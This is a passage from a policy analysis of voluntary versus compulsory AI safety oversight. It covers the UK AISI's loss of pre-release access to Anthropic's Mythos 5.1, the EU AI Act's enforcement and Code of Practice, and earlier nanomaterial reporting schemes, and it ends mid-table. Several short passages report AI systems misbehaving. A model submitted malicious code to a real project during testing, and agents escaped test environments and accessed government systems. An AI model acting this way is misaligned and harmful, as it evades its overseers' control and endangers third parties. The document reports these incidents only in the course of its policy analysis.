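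The restriction lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced the next day that AISI could test leading models before release. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal. In his speech, Narayan credited a summit with King Charles where ministers had talked with technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

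### Did Anthropic decline?

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also used the word "declined". The best evidence of what happened is a letter that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, sent that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not had access to the model. He wrote that AISI was still in daily contact with Anthropic, which had made clear at the launch that nobody outside the United States had the model. In the passages quoted in the press, he did not blame Anthropic or mention a request from Washington.

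In its launch announcement, Anthropic limited the model to a set of American organisations and added that it was working with the American government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, from the Greek outlet enikos.gr. A company that simply did not want British testers would have had no reason to add this.

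The evidence for the White House request is good but indirect. Politico relied on a senior American official and another person with knowledge of the matter, and a British official confirmed its report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report and has not confirmed that it withheld the model because of the request.

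Early in September, before the request became public, some British officials told the Financial Times that they suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Later reports suggest that the shift was in US government policy and that the companies were following it.

This explanation does not easily account for why AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations after an American government review. Either American policy tightened over the summer or something else was different about Mythos 5.1. The difference may have been an accident during AISI's testing in July, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, but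 Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations. Nobody has publicly connected the pause with AISI's exclusion, though, and it would not explain why American testers still had access.

The official's description of the policy fits GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had submitted Astra to the American review, so AISI could have tested it second without breaking any rule about who went first. On this account, the White House asked companies to have AISI test their models after the Americans. That order matters a great deal for a pre-release review, because if a company launches its model as soon as the American tests finish, AISI has no time to test it before release.

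The word "declined" is therefore misleading if it suggests that Anthropic objected to British testing. The company still had a choice, since the White House had made a request and nobody has identified a legal order behind it. But the US government had forced Anthropic's two best models off the market in June and could presumably do so again. According to enikos.gr, the companies had to choose between leaving out AISI and displeasing the White House. A threat of British legislation would have done little to change Anthropic's decision, because Washington could hurt the company faster and more severely than Parliament could.

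The episode also complicates counts of participation. In early September, Anthropic was working with the US government's testers, which is probably why it was absent from the British scheme. Judged by British testing alone, it looked like a holdout, because OpenAI had just submitted Astra.

### What two committees asked for

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill on 14 September. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee said that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release that poses unacceptable risks, and that developers deal with AISI voluntarily. It wanted a single AI regulator, heavier duties for higher-risk systems and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

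The launch of Mythos 5.1 cannot have been the main cause of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and approved the report on 9 September 2026, eight days after the launch. Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. One example is the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. These problems would exist even if AISI had tested every frontier model.

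The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, is a better test of the claim that refusals lead to compulsion, because it knew about Mythos 5.1 before it reported. But its interest also began earlier, as it had asked to meet AISI in July. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months before AISI offered a date when MPs were away.

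On 13 October the committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then AISI and senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

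Its report followed on 18 November, eleven weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British protection:

1. Ministers have not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to get access to models.
3. Developers do not need independent verification of their safety claims.
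4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are inadequate.
5. Developers of high-risk systems need not produce an independently scrutinised safety assessment before release.
6. Nobody has a duty to report incidents and near misses.
7. No authority can halt unsafe development or deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for models that a developer cannot take back after release.
9. Liability is unclear, and victims lack good routes to redress.
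10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Events in September exposed the second gap. According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL) summary of the report, AISI's work "depends on voluntary cooperation and its ability to access talent", and independent evaluators "lack guaranteed access". The committee wanted to fill the gap with an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

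In legal terms, this would take Britain from voluntary review almost to an approval regime. The regulator would not have to approve every model, but it could block a model's release, and developers of high-risk systems would need a safety assessment before releasing them.

The committee wanted the regulator to be separate from AISI, much as NASA and the FAA divide the handling of pilots' safety reports. But the resemblance is limited, because the committee also wanted AISI's technical evidence to inform ministers' decisions about acceptable risk. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name, as NASA removes pilots' names, would do little to hide its identity. Developers might well assume that telling AISI something meant telling the regulator.

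The committee's call moderately supports the weak claim. Parliamentarians cited the lack of guaranteed access as a reason for legislating, soon after a prominent failure of access. But the 2024 committee had raised the same worry more than two years earlier. Seven or eight of the ten gaps would also remain even if every company had submitted every model.

The committee also had a stronger reason available, since its report opened by describing how agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports several such disclosures in September, along with calls for a slowdown from the heads of four leading laboratories. A backbencher's bill on superintelligence was also before Parliament, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, although such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

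### The redacted METR report

The clearest British refusal came after the committee had reported and concerned documents instead of a model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, had examined internal data at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its report of 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to the research.

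On 27 November Byrne asked why Anthropic had redacted parts of the report before publication. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) said the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote.

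Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had defended the redactions in similar terms a month earlier, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

That is a reasonable argument against publication. It is weaker against showing the material to a committee in private, though Anthropic would have to trust MPs to keep a valuable secret. Select committees can formally demand documents, but the Commons, which last fined anyone in 1666, has no practical way to punish someone who refuses. A statutory regulator with confidentiality rules could see such material with less risk of a leak, and that is probably a better argument for the committee's bill than Mythos 5.1 was. No foreign government is known to have asked Anthropic to keep the METR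 redactions from Parliament.

### The government's position

Ministers have avoided committing to a position. After Byrne wrote on 16 September to ask about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a fuller answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. He said AI was at a "tipping point" and proposed that humans stay in control of it, that developers be open about risks and report incidents, that independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and that AI benefit the public. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham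 Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He offered companies AISI's help in evaluating their models and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. A bill is unlikely before 2028 if the government waits for the compact. The business committee had asked for one in the next session and warned ministers not to let the search for an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

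Waiting also lets other governments influence whether Britain legislates. When Burnham proposed a single set of global principles in September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Burnham has since described more pressing dangers, including an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said had been "enabled using AI tools", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Such an attack could prompt a government to legislate sooner than a missing test result would.

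### What a British duty could reach

A serious argument for waiting is that Britain is the home regulator of few of the major AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

Parliament can impose duties on foreign companies that serve British users, as it did in the Online Safety Act of 2023, but enforcing them is harder. In October 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. Frontier developers have much more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, including staff, offices and large customers, so most would probably comply with a reasonable demand.

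Pre-release access is harder to require by law, because the law would have to specify what triggers the duty. A duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone there. A company could also launch a model in the United States first and deal with British testers later, while British hospitals and banks were exposed to attackers using the model from abroad.

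Parliament could instead write a duty covering every frontier model made by a company that does business in Britain, wherever the model is released. That duty would have covered Mythos 5.1, and it might have helped Anthropic answer an informal request from Washington, since the company could have said it had no choice under British law. But the American government could have turned its request into an export-control order, as it did in June. Anthropic would then have had to break one country's law or leave one country's market, and it would have been very unlikely to leave the American one.

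So the power to compel access would work best against a company that was reluctant for its own reasons, such as delay, secrecy or cost. It would be weakest when the company's government was the obstacle, as happened in September. The business committee recognised part of this problem and asked ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for the G20 presidency, including cooperation on access to models.

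The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* reports a similar warning about dependence and uses the June directive as its example. Narayan, who had just won back AISI's access, was equally cautious when asked in October how long the arrangement would last. He said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

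## European Union: a voluntary code backed by law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models, and a company that refuses risks a fine. British MPs want the same power for their own regulator. The EU also has a voluntary scheme for these models, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the law came first. The AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission published the Code three weeks before that date to give companies a way to show they comply.

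### What the Act requires

The duties apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires all of them to keep technical documentation, give information about their models to the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk". As Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, reported for Reuters, their developers must:

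- evaluate the model and run adversarial tests on it
- assess and reduce its risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission
- protect the model against theft and misuse

These risks go well beyond the cyber capabilities that Trump's June order covers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear disasters, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people and threats to their basic rights.

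The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Developers must notify the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, of any such model, but they do not need permission to release it. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the German trade site etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Act therefore falls between mandatory disclosure and an approval regime.

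Legislators left the duties broad on purpose. The think tank interface explains that specific rules for a fast-moving technology can be obsolete before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure what to do. Independent experts drafted the Code to fill in the detail, consulting companies and others. Under Article 56 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission could impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Developers therefore negotiated under the threat of imposed rules, though these would only have set the details of an existing law.

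### What signing changes

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow it.

A company that does not sign has to devise its own measures, report them to the AI Office and show that they satisfy the Act, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, noted that under the Commission's guidelines such companies can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can also sign only some chapters, but it loses the easier way to show compliance for any chapter it leaves out.

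| | Signed the whole Code | Signed the safety chapter only | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | xAI | Meta |
| Duties under the Act | All that apply to its models | All that apply to its models | All that apply to its models |
| How it shows compliance on safety | Follows the Code | Follows the Code | Its own measures |
| How it shows compliance on transparency and copyright | Follows the Code | Its own measures | Its own measures |

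William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned of a "two-tier system", because the Commission had promised to treat signatories that fell short in the first year as acting in good faith. This advantage was limited, because the Commission could not fine any company under these rules until August 2026, whether or not it had signed. Signing may bring a larger advantage now. When the Commission confirmed the Code, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face smaller fines and less scrutiny.

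### Who signed and who refused

Meta had declined an earlier scheme, the AI Pact, which asked companies to adopt the Act's main obligations before the legal deadlines. About 100 companies signed it, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but Meta, Apple and X did not, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said at the time that private companies were "entitled to make their own decisions".

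But he said that companies that did not sign the Code "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The list includes France's Mistral but not the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

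Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also argued that it would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on them.

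Kaplan's complaint about scope had some basis in an earlier draft. Fortune (2025) found that the December 2024 draft went substantially beyond the wording of the Act. For example, it asked companies to make reasonable efforts to check whether other people's datasets complied with copyright law. But the drafters revised the text before the final version, and in the parts of his statement that the press quoted, Kaplan did not say which measures he objected to.

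Copyright is a plausible reason for Meta's refusal to sign. The Code bars companies from training on pirated material, and authors were then suing Meta in the United States over its use of pirated books. But if copyright had been Meta's only objection, it could have signed just the safety chapter, as xAI did.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with annual sales of $200 billion, roughly Meta's size, the maximum fine would be $6 billion. Engadget's figure of 7% is the Act's maximum for banned practices, such as manipulative AI systems. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August specifies how companies must grant access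 and how the Commission chooses independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

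In its safety requests, the Commission asked developers of advanced models how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on those evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission sent separate requests, on transparency and copyright, to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

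Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a related reason for leaving some developers out of the safety requests, saying the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. So within about three weeks of gaining its powers, the Commission was using those powers on companies that had stayed out of a voluntary process. This is some of the clearest evidence in any of the AI cases that staying out can bring compulsion, though the compulsion here was a binding request to particular companies under an existing law. The missing summaries were also possible breaches of the Act, so the Commission might have written to these companies even if they had joined the talks.

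OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies closest to a formal investigation, had both signed the Code. They told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By October Virkkunen had confirmed that the Commission was demanding information from both companies and from several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission then sent follow-up questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

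Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. No fines on developers under these rules had been reported by early December.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models escaped during testing and the Act exempts some research, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also noted. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*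 (2026). If she is wrong, the EU's controls on internal testing have the same gap that British MPs found in the UK's.

### Meta's newer models

Meta's models had probably crossed the systemic-risk threshold before it refused the Code. AiNews gives an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 4. Meta released that model in April 2025, before the duties began, so it has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Muse models came out in 2026 and get no such delay if Meta offers them in the EU. Even if training Muse Wonder took only a quarter of the computation estimated for Llama 4, it would still exceed the threshold.

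Meta can't escape the Act's safety duties for Muse Wonder by publishing the model's weights. The Act excuses open models from some documentation duties, but not if they have systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explained in September in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. When Muse Wonder came out in October, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's choice about publishing the weights would decide what it owed under the Act, but this is true only for a less capable model.

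The Commission has not said whether Meta received any of the August requests. Euractiv asked Meta and four other developers, and none had replied by publication. More than a year after the refusal, there is no public sign that the Commission has treated Meta more harshly than the companies that signed.

Meta is also willing to sign a European code when it likes the contents. In July 2026 it joined nearly 200 organisations in signing a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, days before the labelling duty became enforceable, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026). In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's policy chief for Europe, said signing reflected work on labels that the company had begun in 2024, and warned against overwhelming users with too many of them. As with the White House commitments,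 a company can more easily commit to something it already does.

### What a refusal costs

In the six-firm example, refusing saved a company the cost of joining but made a law more likely for everyone. In the EU the law already exists, so refusing the Code cannot bring it about, and a company cannot rely on other companies' signatures to prevent it. The choice depends on which way of proving compliance is cheaper for the company. A large developer with many lawyers might reasonably prefer its own way, particularly if it thinks the Code requires more than the Act does.

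The European case therefore does not support the strong claim. It does show that a government can keep a scheme voluntary while still holding companies that decline to the underlying legal duty. Meta must evaluate its most capable models whether or not it signs the code, whereas in the United States, federal testers had no agreed access to its models before release because it did not take part in CAISI's testing.

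European rules can also affect voluntary schemes and laws elsewhere. The Code played a part in the debate over New York's RAISE Act, and an older EU rule pushed American investment banks into a voluntary supervision scheme in the United States.

### The critics and the Commission's reply

Many European companies shared Meta's worries. In a July 2025 letter, nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, and complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulations (quoted in Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). City AM's *Meta* puts the number of companies behind the letter at more than 110, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens, and reports Kaplan's warning that smaller firms lack Meta's resources to comply.

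The complaint about vagueness is fair, since a company that declines the Code has only the Act's broad wording and the Commission's non-binding guidelines to work from. The Commission replies that companies wanting certainty can sign. That works only if the Code adds little to the Act's requirements. Otherwise companies have to choose between uncertainty and extra duties, which was Kaplan's objection.

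There is less evidence that the Act slows releases in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that handle both images and text from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. But its dispute then was mainly about data-protection law, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply. Virkkunen is more worried about rushed releases. She told dpa that competition could lead companies to release products they had not tested enough, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

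The Commission refused a general pause, but the companies later got part of what they wanted. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), although large technology companies had also complained that they needed more time to comply.

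Other critics think the Commission is too trusting. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

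The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to figures Pisonero Hernández reported before enforcement began. They have to cover every company with a model above the threshold, including those reluctant to cooperate.

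## Nanomaterials: reporting schemes that few joined

In the late 2000s Britain and the United States each asked makers of nanomaterials to report voluntarily, as neither country then had a reporting duty written for these materials. Engineered nanomaterials are substances that companies deliberately make in particles or structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), because familiar materials can behave differently at that size. Gold, for example, can turn red or purple. Regulators had few safety studies to go on. *EPA Proposes Reporting Requirements for Nanoscale Materials*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that in the United States a company that began making an already listed chemical at the nanoscale did not have to notify anyone.

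### Britain's thirteen submissions

Britain's environment department, Defra, proposed its Voluntary Reporting Scheme in March 2006. Defra wanted whatever data companies already had on a material's properties, uses and hazards. The scheme covered "free" materials, meaning those not fixed inside a solid, with at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres. It set no minimum production volume, and Defra did not expect anyone to fill in the whole form. Universities were also invited to take part.

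Several respondents to the consultation predicted trouble and wanted reporting to be compulsory from the start. Defra (2006) replied that it lacked the evidence to justify this. That was close to circular, since the scheme's purpose was to collect evidence. But Defra also argued that a voluntary scheme could start collecting it sooner, and promised to act as fast as possible if the evidence showed a need for more controls. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering broadly supported the scheme, provided it did not delay the research they wanted into health and environmental risks.

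The scheme opened in September 2006 for two years. By April 2007 Defra had six submissions and believed more were coming, according to *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007). By May 2008 it had nine, seven of them from industry, and none had arrived since December. The final count was 13, fewer than the 15 companies and trade associations that had answered the consultation on the scheme.

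In 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent advisory body, recommended compulsory reporting. In its June reply, the UK Government (2009) leaned towards a revised voluntary scheme and said it would reconsider compulsory reporting if industry did not respond to that scheme. It also wanted any scheme to fit with REACH, the EU law that requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Ministers accepted that this threshold was a problem for nanomaterials, which companies often make in small amounts.

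Britain never set up its own compulsory register, despite very low participation in the voluntary scheme, two official hints that reporting could become compulsory and a recommendation from the government's own advisers. The government agreed with the Royal Commission that there was no evidence of actual harm from nanomaterials, which left ministers under little pressure to act. British companies eventually came under a duty from the EU, which required REACH registrations to include information on nanoscale forms from January 2020, more than 11 years after the voluntary scheme closed.

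### The American programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008. It had two tiers:

- In the Basic Program, companies reported what they already knew about their materials, including how they made and used them and how they controlled the risks. EPA asked for this within six months.
- In the In-Depth Program, companies agreed to sponsor new tests on representative materials under a plan worked out with EPA.

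To recruit participants, EPA directly approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff spoke about the programme at more than 30 meetings. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials by the six-month deadline. By 8 December 2008, 29 had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had joined the In-Depth Program. When the programme ended in December 2009, the totals had risen only to 31 companies and associations and 132 materials.

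To find out what was missing, EPA needed a list of the nanomaterials on sale. No such list existed, so EPA combined two imperfect sources. The first was Nanowerk, a commercial database. EPA counted a chemical in it as commercially relevant if suppliers offered at least five nanoscale forms. The second was a Wilson Center inventory of consumer products whose makers advertised nanomaterials. From these sources and the companies' own reports, EPA identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form.

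Companies had reported on 28 of the 91 chemicals, and for 13 of those they described only research uses. The remaining 63 chemicals, or 69%, had no report, a share EPA rounded down to "nearly two-thirds". The gap was wider for individual materials, since one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the materials likely to be on sale.

This figure is rough. The real gap may have been smaller, because Nanowerk did not separate research samples from commercial products and included foreign suppliers that may never have sold anything in the United States. But neither list would reliably catch a company that used nanomaterials without advertising them. Even if the figure is far off, most materials would still have gone unreported.

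Most of the reports EPA received covered a material's uses and physical properties. Very few included the data EPA most needed, which were studies of toxicity and of what happens to the material in the environment. EPA called the programme successful because it had learned a good deal in under a year, but it also concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, was more critical in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), saying that EPA had limited information on a small fraction of the materials in use.

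### Why companies stayed out

Companies gave some of the usual reasons for declining, and the British consultation recorded them before the scheme began, along with the government's answers.

| Objection | Defra's reply |
|---|---|
| Rivals could learn trade secrets if the data became public | Defra would keep data confidential unless the owner agreed to release it, and would consult the owner about any freedom-of-information request |
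| The form was long, and small firms could not spare the time | Companies could fill in as much or as little as they liked, and could reuse forms prepared for other governments |
| Nobody agreed on what counted as a nanomaterial or how to measure one | Defra set a limit of 200 nanometres and promised to review it as standards bodies finished their work |

The reply on confidentiality was weaker than it sounds, because consulting a company about a freedom-of-information request does not guarantee that its data stay secret. The objection about definitions also had some merit. One respondent accepted an upper limit of 100 nanometres, another wanted 200, and a third opposed any fixed range because novel effects can occur at sizes up to 1,000 nanometres. Several pointed out that many of the measurement techniques did not yet exist. Technology Law Source (2008), a legal blog, reported that in May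 2008 Defra itself was recommending that the scheme's aims and data requirements be stated more clearly.

But these objections probably explain only part of the low turnout. EPA had studied other countries' schemes and concluded that confidentiality, outreach and deadlines were necessary. It provided all three and still received reports on only a tenth of the materials. Neither government gave companies much reason to join. Customers were not asking for the reports, and a company that ignored the request lost nothing.

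Joining could even be risky, because reporting a material could draw EPA's attention in a way that staying out did not. Among the materials that companies reported, EPA identified 18 that might legally be new chemicals. American law requires a company to notify EPA before manufacturing a new chemical for sale. Technology Law Source's *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009) pointed out that some of these companies might therefore have missed a legal step. EPA noted that many of the details about the 18 were provisional and that some materials were still in research, but it used the programme to find several companies that needed to file notices for carbon nanotubes and similar materials.

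Refusing was also easier for these companies than it is for a frontier AI developer, because hundreds of firms made or used nanomaterials. One more company's report would hardly have changed the odds of a law, and newspapers were unlikely to single out one firm for not reporting.

### Nine years to an American rule

In the January 2009 interim report, EPA said it would consider filling the gaps by using section 8(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets it require reports from chemical companies. It proposed a rule on 6 April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017, nine years after the voluntary programme opened and seven after it closed.

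EPA itself connected the rule to poor participation, a link that would otherwise be hard to draw after so long a gap. In its 2015 proposal, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*, the agency recalled that companies had reported on only about 10% of the materials that might be on sale, then said it was proposing the rule to address some of the data needs identified in the interim report. This is the official statement that the weak claim requires, and it is more direct than anything American officials have said about Meta.

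The binding text of EPA's final rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), defines the programme more neutrally, as one under which "some nanoscale material manufacturers and processors voluntarily provided EPA available information". The rule includes this definition because it excuses companies from reporting the same information twice. If every company had taken part fully, EPA would have had little left to collect on existing materials. That gives the strong claim some support too, although EPA also wanted advance notice of new materials, which a two-year programme could not supply.

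Congress had already given EPA the power in 1976, and EPA had opened the file for the rule by 2010. Beveridge & Diamond blames the considerable delay before the proposal on a lengthy review by the White House budget office, which checks important rules before agencies publish them. No disaster had pushed the government to move faster. EPA could also already control nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals. By 2015 it had reviewed more than 170 of them, and it could limit their uses or require protective equipment and tests. These controls covered all nanomaterials except nanoscale versions of older chemicals.

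Definitions took up much of the remaining time. Companies complained that the proposal exempted materials with "trace amounts" of nanoparticles but did not define the term. EPA settled on less than 1% by weight, a cut-off that companies already used in safety data sheets. A material was also reportable only if it had a size-dependent property that was a reason for making it at that size. Many processors said they did not know the particle sizes in the mixtures they bought. EPA answered that they had to report only what they knew or could reasonably find out, for instance by asking a supplier, and that nobody had to run new tests.

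The result was mandatory disclosure. Companies had to report once on each existing form of a material, and on new forms 135 days before making them. Some companies called this a disguised approval regime, and EPA clarified that they could start production before the 135 days had passed. The agency exempted companies with annual sales below $11 million, and estimated industry's costs at about $28 million in the first year and $3 million a year after that.

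Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) called the rule the first federal environmental regulation to require reports specifically on nanoscale materials. EPA published it eight days before Donald Trump first took office. The agency postponed the rule on 12 May, the day it was due to take effect, and it came into force that August. Because the rule rested on a statute and had gone through public comment, the new administration could not end it just by signing an order, the way Trump later ended Biden's AI reporting duty.

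### What compulsory reporting collected

France moved faster, without first running a voluntary scheme like Britain's. A 2009 law set compulsory declaration as a goal, a 2010 law created the duty, and companies sent in their first reports in 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year must declare what it is, how much they handled and what it is for. The fine for failing to declare was small, at up to €3,000 plus €300 for each day of delay. The French register is evidence that a government can legislate without first seeing a voluntary scheme fail.

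| Scheme | Period | Compulsory? | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| British scheme | 2006–2008 | No | 13 submissions |
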